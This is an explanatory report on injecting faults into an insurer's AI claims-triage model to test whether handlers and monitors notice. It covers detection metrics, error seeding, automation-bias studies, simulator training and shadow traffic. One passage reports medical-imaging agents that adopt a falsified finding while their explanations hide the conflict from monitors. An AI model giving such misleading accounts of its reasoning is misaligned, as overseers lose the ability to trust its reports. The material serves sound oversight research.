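Old conversations also complicate switching back. Ganz and colleagues found that a stronger model that inherited a weaker one's work recovered less than half of the quality gap. With the Claude models, abandoning the attempt and starting again solved 79% of tasks at $0.90 each, compared with 69% at $1.61 when the stronger model continued the weaker one's work. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) reports that when a new model receives the history of earlier sessions, its behaviour also shifts towards that of the model that wrote them.

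The insurer's triage requests are independent of one another, so one change at the gateway restores normal answers from the next claim onwards. For an assistant with a memory, the control team would also have to close every conversation the stand-in took part in and delete anything it saved for later sessions.

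## Measuring whether people and monitors notice an injected fault

In an exercise, the control team starts each fault itself, so it knows when each one began and how many there were. After a real incident, an organisation often can't say how quickly it noticed the fault, because nobody recorded when the model's answers began to get worse and investigators have to reconstruct the time afterwards. It also can't count the faults it missed, because a fault that nobody notices leaves no record.

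Suppose one of the insurer's handlers first reports odd routes at 14:50. The control team began altering routes at 13:00, so the detection latency is 110 minutes. After a real fault, the insurer would know only the time of the report.

### Testing a monitor twenty times

Detection latency is the time from the start of a fault to the first alarm it causes, and detection coverage is the fraction of injected faults that cause an alarm. A latency figure means little without the coverage. As Gaikwad points out in the IETF terminology draft, a monitor that catches only one fault in ten can still have a short average latency, because the average leaves out the nine it missed.

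The companion draft by Gaikwad sets out a procedure for each measure:

| Measure | Procedure | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Detection latency | Inject the same fault at least 20 times and time each alarm | Median and 95th percentile, plus the number of faults missed |
| Detection coverage | Use the same trials | Faults caught out of faults injected, with the size of the fault |
| Detection threshold | Test a size halfway between one the monitor catches often enough and one it doesn't, then keep halving the gap | The smallest size shown to reach the target coverage |
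| False detection rate | Run normal traffic for at least as long as all the fault trials together | Number of false alarms and length of the run |

Testers run at least twenty trials for every combination of fault class, size, profile and traffic level. They decide beforehand which signal counts as an alarm and don't change the monitor's settings during the trials. After each trial, they remove the fault and wait for the monitor to settle, because many monitors suppress repeats of a recent alert.

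Suppose the insurer is searching for the threshold, the smallest rise in wrong routes that its monitor catches at least 80% of the time. The monitor catches 19 of 20 rises of ten percentage points but only 11 of 20 rises of five points. The team tries 7.5 points, and the monitor catches 17 of 20. It then tries 6.25 points, and the monitor catches 14, which is too few. The threshold now lies between 6.25 and 7.5 points, a gap of 1.25 points. If the team has decided that a gap of 1.5 points is small enough, it stops and reports a threshold of 7.5 points.

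Twenty trials give only a rough estimate of a monitor's coverage. A monitor that catches 16 of 20 faults has a measured coverage of 80%, but its true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Even a monitor that catches all 20 might miss one fault in seven over a longer series.

False alarms can make coverage look better than it is. The insurer's hourly check on reference claims raises a false alarm in about 3% of runs. Gaikwad's draft gives a monitor at least 20 times its aggregation window, the period of data behind each reading, to detect a fault. For an hourly check that is 20 hours, and the chance of at least one false alarm in that time is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%. If the team counted any alarm as a detection, a monitor that couldn't detect any of the injected faults would appear to detect nearly half of them. Gaikwad therefore requires testers to publish the false detection rate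 with any latency or threshold.

The insurer can't repeat a fault twenty times on its handlers, so one exercise gives a single detection latency for the group. It also gives 50 separate results on whether a handler corrected a wrong route, but correcting a route is not the same as reporting a fault.

### How many answers to review

A small fault can take days to show up, even if someone checks answers every day. Suppose a senior handler re-sorts 50 claims a day and normally finds that the model misrouted 4% of them. A fault raises the rate to 7%. The number of answers the handler must review to detect the change is approximately:

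n = [(z_α√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the normal error rate and p₁ the rate with the fault. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, z_α is 1.645. The test is one-sided, because the insurer is looking only for a rise. For an 80% chance of detecting the fault, z_β is 0.842. This gives:

n = [(1.645 × 0.196 + 0.842 × 0.255) / 0.03]² ≈ 320

Reviewing 320 answers at 50 a day takes more than six days. The insurer would raise the alarm if it found 19 or more errors, when it would expect about 13 in a normal batch and 22 in one with the fault. If the model sorts 600 claims a day, the fault would cause about 115 additional misrouted claims in that time.

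Smaller faults take many more reviews to detect. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 4% to 5.5% would take about 1,175 reviews, or more than 23 days. The fault planned for the exercise raises the error rate from 5% to about 13%, which about 65 reviews would be enough to detect. The exercise can therefore show how the insurer responds to a large fault, but quick detection wouldn't mean that the same staff would notice a small one.

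### Error seeding

The sample-size formula assumes that reviewers spot every error. One way to check this is error seeding, in which someone plants known errors among real work and counts how many the reviewers catch.

The method came from radar, where operators watched screens for hours for aircraft that rarely appeared. Some systems added artificial aircraft, which kept the operators alert and measured their performance. In 1970 the computer scientist Gerald Weinberg suggested hiding known bugs in programs to train and evaluate programmers in the same way. Harlan Mills of IBM then used planted bugs to estimate how many real ones remained.

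Suppose the control team mixes 40 claims with planted wrong routes into 500 ordinary claims. The handlers catch 26 of the planted errors, or 65%. They also catch 13 natural errors, meaning ones the model made on its own. If they catch natural errors at the same rate, the total number of natural errors is:

13 / 0.65 = 20

An estimated seven natural errors therefore got past the handlers. The estimate is rough, because catching 26 of 40 injected faults is compatible with a true catch rate between about 50% and 78%. That uncertainty alone puts the total number of natural errors between 17 and 26, and the true range is wider because chance also affected which natural errors the handlers caught.

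A reviewer who catches 65% of errors would see the error rate rise from 2.6% to 4.55%, instead of from 4% to 7% as in the earlier calculation. Detecting that rise takes about 500 reviews, or ten days.

All of this depends on planted errors being as hard to spot as natural ones. If handlers catch only 40% of natural errors, the 13 they found are out of about 33, and they missed about 20, not seven. The insurer can test the assumption by having two senior handlers re-sort every claim in the batch and then comparing the catch rates for planted and natural errors. It would probably have to combine several batches, because with 40 planted and 20 natural errors, and true catch rates of 65% and 40%, a standard statistical test would detect the difference less than half the time.

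### Fake weapons in real luggage

Many airports plant fake threats during live work using threat image projection (TIP), which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the fake image. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales note that the principle is older than airport screening and quote a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

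TIP gives some evidence on whether planted threats are a fair test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images. They found 34% unrealistic in some way. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, and in others it lay where no attacker would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. Among the bags, unrealistic images were less common where clutter or overlapping objects made the threat harder to see, so the threats in unrealistic images may have been easier to spot.

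*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) compared screeners' TIP scores with their results on covert tests, in which people carried real prohibited items through a checkpoint. The data covered four years at one European airport, with about 1.2 million projected threats and 728 screeners. For 474 of the screeners, the data also included almost 1,200 covert tests. Screeners with better TIP scores were more likely to catch the real items.

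This supports using planted errors to compare people, but it doesn't show that people catch planted and natural errors at the same rate, which the error-seeding estimate of 20 natural errors requires. Scores can rank screeners correctly even if all of them find fake weapons easier to spot than real ones.

Comparing people also takes a lot of planted errors. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from chance. A screener needed about 100 projected threats to reach a reliability of 0.7, provided the threats were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. For decisions about individuals, such as extra training, the recommended minimum is 0.8. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes when a test becomes k times as long:

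r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

By this formula, a reliability of 0.8 takes about 170 threats. Each of the insurer's handlers receives only about four wrong routes in an afternoon. If k is 0.04 for claims, as it is for luggage, the reliability is below 0.1, so the insurer shouldn't use the results to rank its handlers.

Planting errors can also change how carefully people look. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of screening research, people miss more targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. Airports use this effect by adding fake threats, which help to keep screeners alert. The insurer's exercise also makes wrong routes more common, so its handlers may catch a larger share of errors than they would on an ordinary day.

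### Clinicians given wrong advice

Medical researchers have run trials much like the insurer's exercise. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists for automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. The radiologists rated breast X-rays shown with suggested ratings from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

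In the 2025 randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

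According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The rest may never have seen the wrong advice, so the trial measures the effect of offering the advice rather than the effect of reading it.

Errors that nobody planted can also mislead experts. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied the mistakes of a commercial AI tool. Ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme judged 60 cases without the tool, and again with it six weeks later. For cancers that the tool had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. But when the tool wrongly flagged healthy tissue, the readers did better with it than without it, correctly clearing 39% of those cases instead of 21%. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the tool got wrong, so these rates don't describe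 ordinary screening.

The insurer's exercise has the same two kinds of error. Labelling a claim "Pay at once" when it needs an inspection is like missing a cancer, because the handler has no reason to look closer. Labelling a simple claim "Loss adjuster" is like a false alarm. The control team should count the 25 errors of each kind separately, because an average could hide a serious weakness in noticing the first kind.

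Experts don't always give way to wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, medical experts gave up a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This figure understates the risk from wrong advice, because the 560 also include assessments where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets and the general public both rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The insurer should therefore also count how many correct routes its handlers change, since a handler who overrode every route would catch all the planted errors.

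The set-up of the exercise also affects the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions if doing so took extra effort. An exercise screen that makes changing a route easier than usual would make handlers look more alert than they are. A warning can have a similar effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been told about possible errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 82% of those who had not been told.

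### Finding the fault in system records

Once someone notices a problem, an engineer has to work out what kind of fault it is and where it started. Engineers usually do this from telemetry, the software's record of its own calls, timings, errors and outputs.

In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could diagnose faults from such records. They injected ten types of fault into five systems of cooperating agents, producing 250 faulty runs and 25 normal ones. They removed all signs of the injection and asked five models to name the fault type. A random guess would be right about 9% of the time.

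The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right type first in 24.8% of faulty runs. It identified the component at fault in 31%, and got both right in 22%. Its success depended mostly on whether the fault left an obvious trace:

| Injected fault | Runs with the right type among the model's top three guesses |
|---|---|
| A tool returns an error | 24 of 25 |
| A request to another agent times out | 23 of 25 |
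| A tool responds 15 seconds late | 11 of 25 |
| A tool's output is altered | 4 of 25 |
| A safety check approves a request it should block | 1 of 25 |

The models usually classed the last fault as a normal run. DeepSeek-v4-pro correctly recognised 22 of the 25 normal runs, but a low false-alarm rate is less impressive in a detector that also misses most silent faults. The test did not include the strongest closed models of late 2026, or simple rules, which might easily catch a 15-second delay.

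Asking an agent to explain its answer may not help either. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) had agents answer questions about medical images, then gave them a false finding. When the finding came as a sentence attributed to a radiologist, the strongest model abandoned its correct answer in 10 of 13 cases. The agents' explanations almost never mentioned a conflict, and most cited the image itself as the reason for the new answer. A monitor reading only these explanations would have had little reason to raise an alarm. The study was a pilot with 20 questions, and a single language model judged the explanations.

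Zhang and colleagues also gave some models a normal run of the same task for comparison. One model's detection rate rose by 55 percentage points for oversized responses and by 35 for slow tools. The comparison didn't help with the safety check, and results for altered outputs got slightly worse, because seeing a right answer doesn't make a plausible wrong one easier to spot.

An engineer at the insurer would have the same difficulty. In a real incident, somebody would have to re-sort a sample of claims to find the wrong answers before the engineer could use the log to link them to one server.

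## Malfunction training in flight and nuclear control-room simulators

Airlines and nuclear power plants, like the insurer, can't keep repeating faults during normal work, so they rehearse engine failures and coolant leaks in simulators. A training simulator is a copy of a cockpit or control room, driven by a computer model of the aircraft or plant. An instructor inserts a malfunction, the crew responds, and the instruments react to what the crew does.

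The instructor chooses what fails, how badly and when, and these choices make up a simple fault model. The trigger can be a moment in the flight instead of a clock time. In one series of training runs, an engine failed as the aircraft reached 65 knots in one run, as the pilot raised the landing gear lever in another, and at 310 feet in a third.

### A simulator for one plant

US nuclear operators usually train on a plant-referenced simulator, which copies the control room of one plant. The main rule on its accuracy, 10 CFR 55.46 (eCFR, *§ 55.46 Simulation facilities*), requires it to respond as the plant would to operators' actions and to the accidents it is meant to cover. If licence applicants use it to gain experience controlling the reactor, its core model must match the plant's most recent fuel load.

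The company running the plant must test the simulator throughout its life, correct the discrepancies it finds, and show inspectors any test failures it hasn't yet corrected. The eCFR defines this performance testing as comparing the simulator with the plant's "actual or predicted" performance.

The technical details are in the standard ANSI/ANS-3.5. The latest edition is ANSI's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training and Examination* (2018), but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing* links the agency's simulator inspections to the 2009 edition. According to the American Nuclear Society (ANS), the 2009 edition requires a test of the simulated core every fuel cycle. The simulator must meet the same acceptance criteria as the real reactor, though each plant devises its own method of showing this.

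Since 2001, applicants have been able to gain some of their required experience on a simulator instead of the real controls. Vick and Goodman, in *Implementation of 10 CFR 55.46*, attribute the change to more accurate simulators and more than 14 years of successful use.

### A catalogue of malfunctions

A licensed operator's training never finishes. Under 10 CFR 55.59, in eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, each requalification programme lasts at most two years, and the next one follows promptly. Operators take a written examination and, every year, an operating test. The rule also lists 27 operations and malfunctions to practise:

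| How often | Number of items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 12 | Starting up, shutting down, loss of coolant, loss of electrical power, loss of feedwater |
| Every two years | 15 | Misplaced control rod, steam line break, faulty automatic control system, failed nuclear instrument |

Some entries specify variations, such as loss of coolant, which covers large and small leaks, inside and outside the containment building, and working out the leak rate. The failed instrument is the item most like a wrong answer from the insurer's model, because it may give operators a believable but false reading. A plant can replace the list with its own programme if the NRC approves one based on a systematic analysis of the job.

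Supervisors and training staff observe each operator, and those who do badly enter an accelerated programme. To stay active, a power reactor operator must also complete at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must work at least 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duties.

The rule also allows operators to practise at the plant's real control panel, where they discuss what they would do and need not touch the controls. In the simulator, they can carry out those actions.

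### Building and grading a scenario

NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*, known as NUREG-1021, describes how to turn malfunctions into an examination:

1. The author sets the objectives, such as diagnosing an abnormal condition or using the emergency procedures.
2. The author chooses realistic starting conditions. Some equipment may be out of service and maintenance may be under way, and these details may or may not matter later. The author changes them often so that crews can't predict what is coming.
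3. The author selects a sequence of events. One failure can cause or worsen another, but the crew needs time to analyse each, and no event should completely hide the symptoms of another.
4. The author defines critical tasks, with clear limits for success and failure.

A scenario might start at reduced power with one pump under repair. A pressure instrument fails, then a feedwater pump stops, then a steam line breaks. An alarm that the crew only has to acknowledge doesn't belong in the test unless it sets up a later event or tests the crew's knowledge of the plant's operating limits.

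The guide shows why the limits matter with the example of an instruction to start a pump "if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch". This is a poor standard because an operator could wait until the pressure reached zero and still meet it. Causing an automatic safety action, such as a shutdown, or making a manual one necessary is a significant deficiency if the expected response would have avoided it. For a first licence, the operators work as a crew, but examiners grade each applicant individually.

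To keep the examination secret, the NRC does not let plants reuse a scenario even the next day, even when the applicants have signed a confidentiality agreement, according to *Operator Licensing Program Feedback*. Staff who know the contents may not coach applicants.

### Emergencies that pilots can predict

Airline pilots also return to the simulator regularly for training and skill checks. Aviation rules require standardised checks, so pilots often know which emergencies to expect. Airlines can organise training sessions in the same predictable way.

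Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested how well such training carries over to less familiar situations. They gave 18 active Boeing 747 pilots emergencies in a realistic simulator, presented as they are in training. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, all 18 responded correctly every time. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways, pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

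The three emergencies were a stall (in which the wings lose lift), a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* notes that pilots also responded more slowly when an event surprised them. The unfamiliar versions may have been harder as well as less expected, so surprise may not explain the whole difference.

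Real crews have made similar mistakes. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* cites the 2009 crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 in New York State, in which the crew responded to an unexpected stall by pulling back on the controls, overriding the aircraft's automatic protection.

Evidence-based training is one attempt to move away from predictable checks. The International Civil Aviation Organization published a manual on it in 2013. Airlines choose its scenarios using data from accidents and everyday flights. Instructors assess general skills, such as communication and managing workload, instead of focusing on a fixed list of manoeuvres.

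### Practice with and without surprises

In an experiment published in 2018, researchers at Delft University of Technology and TNO, a Dutch research institute, tested whether less predictable practice would help. Twenty airline pilots, split into two groups of ten, each flew 14 practice runs in a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft. Each run included an engine or rudder failure, and both groups practised each kind equally often.

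| | Predictable group | Variable group |
|---|---|---|
| Before a new malfunction | Pilots learned what would fail and how to respond | Pilots learned only that something would fail |
| Order | All runs of one kind, then the next kind | The three kinds of run alternated |
| Details | Mostly the same from run to run | Timing, side of the failure and some of the wind conditions varied |

The runs came in pairs, and between the two runs in each pair the researchers told the variable group what the malfunction was and how to respond correctly.

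The main test took place at a different airport. One engine gradually lost most of its power, and later the rudder lost 80% of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots in the variable group landed on the runway. In the predictable group, only two landed on the runway, four lost control of the aircraft, and four landed somewhere else.

During practice, the variable group had taken longer to identify some of the failures, so an instructor who judged the two methods by how smoothly practice went would probably have chosen the worse one.

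The groups did about equally well in a second test with an unrelated fault, a speed indicator that slowly drifted away from the true speed. Varied practice seems to have taught the pilots how an aircraft with uneven thrust behaves, but there was no clear sign that it made them better at noticing faults in general. The groups were small, and the tests came too soon after the practice to show how long the benefit lasts.

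A later study by some of the same researchers, Landman (2023), compared pilots who brought on a stall themselves with pilots who took over from a paused simulator and had to recover at once. In a surprise test, the first group pushed the nose down less aggressively. Watching the stall develop helped, even though bringing it on meant departing from normal procedure.

In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) separated surprise from startle, the bodily reaction to something sudden and threatening. They had 26 pilots respond to spoken numbers during eight simulated flights. Pilots who reported more startle responded more slowly, but surprise had no significant effect. Wrong routes on a claims screen may surprise a handler but are unlikely to startle them, so a claims simulator has little need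 for flashing lights and alarms.

### Practising with an unreliable assistant

The insurer's handlers need to respond to a faulty assistant, which is a different skill from managing a failed engine. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey studied this skill in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, the aid failed to sound alarms for some participants, while the others were only told that it might fail.

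Participants who had experienced missed alarms later relied less on the alarms and overlooked fewer problems. But they were just as likely as the others to follow a wrong diagnosis. Much as in the Delft experiment, practice with one kind of failure did not protect them against another.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier research, reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias in beginners or experts. Bahner and colleagues' result on missed alarms suggests that some training can help, but the insurer shouldn't assume that a good session will fix the problem.

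Expertise also gives only limited protection. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made teaching decisions with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong and came as a label without an explanation, tutors made the wrong choice 66% of the time and the public 76%. When the AI explained its reasoning in text, the two groups did not differ significantly. A claim summary that supports a wrong route may weaken an experienced handler's advantage in the same way.

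*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Ohio State University's account of its team's study of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, recommends testing people and AI together across good, mediocre and poor AI performance. A session of only faults would teach handlers to distrust every answer.

### How far the analogy holds

Malfunction training depends on a validated model, a catalogue of malfunctions, licensed crews, regular repetition and a debriefing after each run. The model is the hardest of these for the insurer to copy.

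A plant simulator is based on known physics, which is especially useful for accidents that the plant has never had, because engineers can compare the simulator only with predictions. A newer rule for commercial reactors, also in eCFR, covers plants that have no fuel yet and requires their simulators to reproduce the first fuel load that the plant intends to use.

No comparable theory predicts how a language model's answers to burst-pipe claims would change after a faulty server update. Anthropic's published incidents had varied symptoms, and its own evaluations missed several of them. The insurer's control team can verify that its proxy altered the chosen routes, but not that a real fault would have altered them. A deliberately weakened model may also fail differently from the real one.

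One reply is that crews can train on symptoms without knowing the cause. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, US nuclear plants adopted emergency procedures based on symptoms such as falling pressure, so that operators could keep the reactor safe before they had diagnosed the fault. The insurer's first steps are also the same whether the fault lies in a server, a prompt or a cheaper model. Handlers should report wrong routes, and the team leader should stop the crew from relying on them.

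This is a good argument for practising detection and containment, but not repair, because engineers need to know the cause before they can decide when the model is safe to use again. Nuclear engineers can also test a symptom-based procedure against many simulated causes, while the insurer can only test its own on the faults it has thought of.

There is also a risk of teaching the wrong symptoms. If every simulated fault puts a wrong route above a correct summary, handlers will learn to look for a mismatch. They may then trust an answer in which the route and the summary are wrong in the same way. The insurer therefore needs a catalogue with several kinds of symptom:

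| Symptom | What to vary | First response |
|---|---|---|
| No answer, or a very slow one | Error message or endless wait | Sort by hand |
| Wrong route, correct summary | Kind of claim, direction of the error | Report it and check other recent claims |
| Wrong route, matching wrong summary | Invented or missing facts | Check the original documents |
| Another customer's details in a summary | One claim or many | Stop using the model and tell the privacy officer |
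| Refusal to handle some claims | The topic that triggers it | Sort those claims by hand |

The catalogue needs regular revision. A plant's equipment stays much the same for years, but a provider can replace its model in an afternoon.

Licensed crews have authority as well as skill. A reactor operator can shut down the reactor, but a claims handler may not know who is allowed to switch off the model. Handlers also have no equivalent of the operators' minimum number of shifts. Someone who joined after the model was introduced may never have sorted a full day's claims by hand, so the insurer should schedule some manual work before relying on it as a fallback.

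How often an exercise can be repeated depends mostly on cost. Debriefing is the easiest part of simulator training to copy in a live exercise, because the control team has a record of every altered AI answer, just as a simulator instructor knows exactly what failed.

### A session at the claims desk

The insurer could divide its twelve handlers into two crews of six and train each for an afternoon. Each crew would work in a copy of the claims system with a team leader and a duty engineer. An instructor in another room would control the injection proxy and answer calls as the provider's support desk. Everyone would know they were in a simulator, but not which runs contained a fault.

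| Time | Activity |
|---|---|
| 13:00 | Briefing on the system and on how to report a problem |
| 13:15 | Run 1: "pay at once" appears above summaries of serious damage |
| 13:55 | Debriefing |
| 14:10 | Run 2: no fault |
| 14:50 | Debriefing |
| 15:05 | Run 3: burst-pipe claims get wrong routes, with summaries altered to match |
| 15:45 | Debriefing |
| 16:00 | Run 4: the model slows down, and the gateway switches to a backup that sends simple claims to the fraud team |
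| 16:40 | Final debriefing |

Six handlers normally sort about 50 claims in 40 minutes. Altering one route in twelve would produce only about four errors per run, too few for everyone to see one. In runs 1 and 3, the instructor would instead alter ten answers in the last 30 minutes, or roughly one in four. The session can train handlers to recognise and contain a fault, but they will be more alert at that error rate than on an ordinary day, so the insurer would still need the unannounced afternoon to measure everyday vigilance.

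"Switch off the model if it becomes unreliable" would be as poor a standard as the one for the pump, because the team leader could wait until closing time and still comply. The insurer could set these critical tasks for runs 1 and 3:

- A report reaches the team leader within 15 minutes of the first altered answer appearing on a screen.
- Within 15 minutes of that report, the crew re-sorts the ten most recent claims by hand, without looking at the model's answers.
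- If the model misrouted two or more of the ten, the crew stops using its routes.

Re-sorting ten claims would take six handlers just under ten minutes. If the model normally misroutes 5% of claims and the fault adds ten errors to the last 37 or so claims, the check has about an 86% chance of finding at least two errors. In the fault-free run, the same check would lead the crew to stop the model about 9% of the time. The instructor should not mark the crew down for stopping it, since the crew followed the procedure. A crew that abandoned the model in run 2 without checking would have made the equivalent of an avoidable reactor shutdown.

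The insurer should use the results to improve the crew's training and procedures, not to rate individual handlers, because grading may get in the way of learning. Sepulcri, van Paassen and colleagues (2025) designed their experiment in *Effects of Performance Pressure on Learning During Recurrent Pilot Training* around the concern that performance pressure makes training less effective.

The second crew needs different claims and a different order of runs, because the two crews will talk to each other. A handler who has already heard about the burst pipes will spot them at once.

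In each debriefing, the instructor would ask the handlers what they had noticed before showing them the altered answers. The instructor could also put any unreported corrections side by side to show the crew how early it could have recognised the pattern.

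## Shadow traffic, staging replicas and digital twins

During an exercise, the insurer's handlers work in a staging replica of the claims system, which is a separate installation of the same software with its own data. Shadow traffic and digital twins also let an organisation inject faults without affecting customers. Shadow traffic is a copy of real requests, sent to a second model or system whose answers nobody uses. A digital twin is a computer model of a whole operation, updated with live data.

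*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends introducing an automated controller in stages: tests in a simulator, replay in a digital twin, shadow mode, and only then a small share of real traffic. The three settings approach production in much the same order:

| | Staging replica | Digital twin | Shadow traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Recorded or invented | Simulated, starting from the live situation | A copy of each live request |
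| Answers | Staff work with them | They feed into the simulated operation | The system logs or discards them |
| Possible faults | Almost any, from wrong routes to dead servers | Any that someone can express in numbers, such as a three-hour outage | Delays, errors and wrong answers on the copied path |
| Real load | Lost, unless the team recreates it | Calculated | Kept |
| Real staff behaviour | Partly kept | Lost; the model contains assumptions about it | Lost |
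| Real consequences | Lost | Estimated | Lost |

The methods rank differently for staff because only the staging replica lets a handler act on a wrong route, even though its data least resemble live data.

### Copying live requests

AWS describes the usual data flow for shadow tests in SageMaker, its service for running models. SageMaker sends each request to the production model and a copy to the shadow model. It returns only the production model's answer to the application, and logs or discards the shadow model's answer. Some AI gateways can do the same. According to *A/B Testing*, in the documentation for the LiteLLM gateway, the "silent" model answers in the background without delaying or changing the user's answer.

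The insurer could use this arrangement to test its monitor without a second model. The gateway could duplicate each genuine answer, alter some of the duplicates and pass them to a second copy of the monitor. The control team could inject the same fault twenty times into copies of real traffic, at busy and quiet times, and count the alarms.

Shadow traffic can also be used to compare two models. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* describes Diffy, a proxy that sends each request to an old and a new version of a service and reports differences in their responses. Diffy treats two versions as equivalent if they give similar responses to enough varied requests. This works for claim routes, which have only three possible values, but less well for summaries, because a language model can word the same facts differently each time. The comparison also misses any mistake that both versions make.

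Shadow traffic can still affect production through shared systems. If each copied claim triggers its own policy search, 600 claims cause 1,200 searches, and the real database may slow down. An agent that can take actions is a bigger problem, because discarding its final answer doesn't undo the actions it has already taken. A shadow claims assistant therefore needs a dummy payment system, as does an exercise that drops payment confirmations.

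### Wrong answers that nobody sees

Hospitals use shadow traffic in what they call "silent trials". McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) list several other names for the practice in *Artificial intelligence in context*. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. For six months in 2024, a model predicted on admission how long each of 1,052 heart patients would stay. The hospital stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them and compared them with the actual lengths of stay.

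*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a similar trial in the UK's National Health Service. The paper presents hiding the AI's outputs from radiologists as a safety advantage, since it eliminates the risk of automation bias. It also meant the trial could not measure that bias, because radiologists never saw a wrong suggestion they could follow.

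According to *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, a silent deployment shows how often a model's outputs match real outcomes, while evidence about human review comes from what reviewers do with those outputs, such as accepting, editing or overriding them. A silent trial at the insurer could therefore show that a backup model misroutes one claim in five, but not how many of those errors the twelve handlers would let through. Practice varies between hospitals, and the 2026 review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* concludes that silent evaluation is useful but not yet standardised.

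### When an agent leaves the recorded path

Copied traffic suits the insurer's triage model because each claim needs only one answer. Suppose the insurer also has a chat assistant for policyholders. The production assistant asks a customer when the pipe burst, and the customer replies "Tuesday night". The shadow assistant, given the same opening message, asks whether anyone has turned off the water. It then receives "Tuesday night" as the answer, and the conversation is no longer one that a customer would have had.

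Agents drift in the same way when they work alone. Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026), in *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, recorded agents on 80 hardware-design and security tasks. They then replayed the recordings and, separately, ran the same tasks afresh:

| Compared with the recording | Replay | Fresh run |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per session, 95th percentile | Up to 1.18 times | Up to 4.98 times |
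| Overlap in the tools used at each step | 87–90% | 20–30% |

The replay stays close to the original run partly because it is designed to reuse the recorded tool results and to make the model call a tool where the original did, often the same one. This is useful for testing load, but it would hide much of an agent's reaction to a fault, such as trying a different tool.

Gretz and colleagues replayed their own recorded sessions to size a new installation of open-weight models, and found a problem before launch. The sessions all began with the same long block of text. The router gave priority to machines that had already processed that block, so it sent most of the traffic to the first few and left the others almost idle. Public recordings of other companies' traffic had not revealed this because their sessions share no common opening. The insurer should likewise fill its replica with its own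 claims rather than a supplier's samples.

A replay can diverge from the original run even when it involves no model. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) took 71 failed agent runs and reran the recorded code in a fresh copy of the environment. Only 42 runs matched the original on every check, compared with 68 when they reset the random-number generator before each step. Most of the gap between the two counts came from differences in harmless text, such as the expiry time of a login, and it shrank to four runs when they compared only the databases and test results. But one pair of copies passed every check and still behaved differently when Liu and Lu ran the same further program in both, with one copy accepting a login credential that the other refused.

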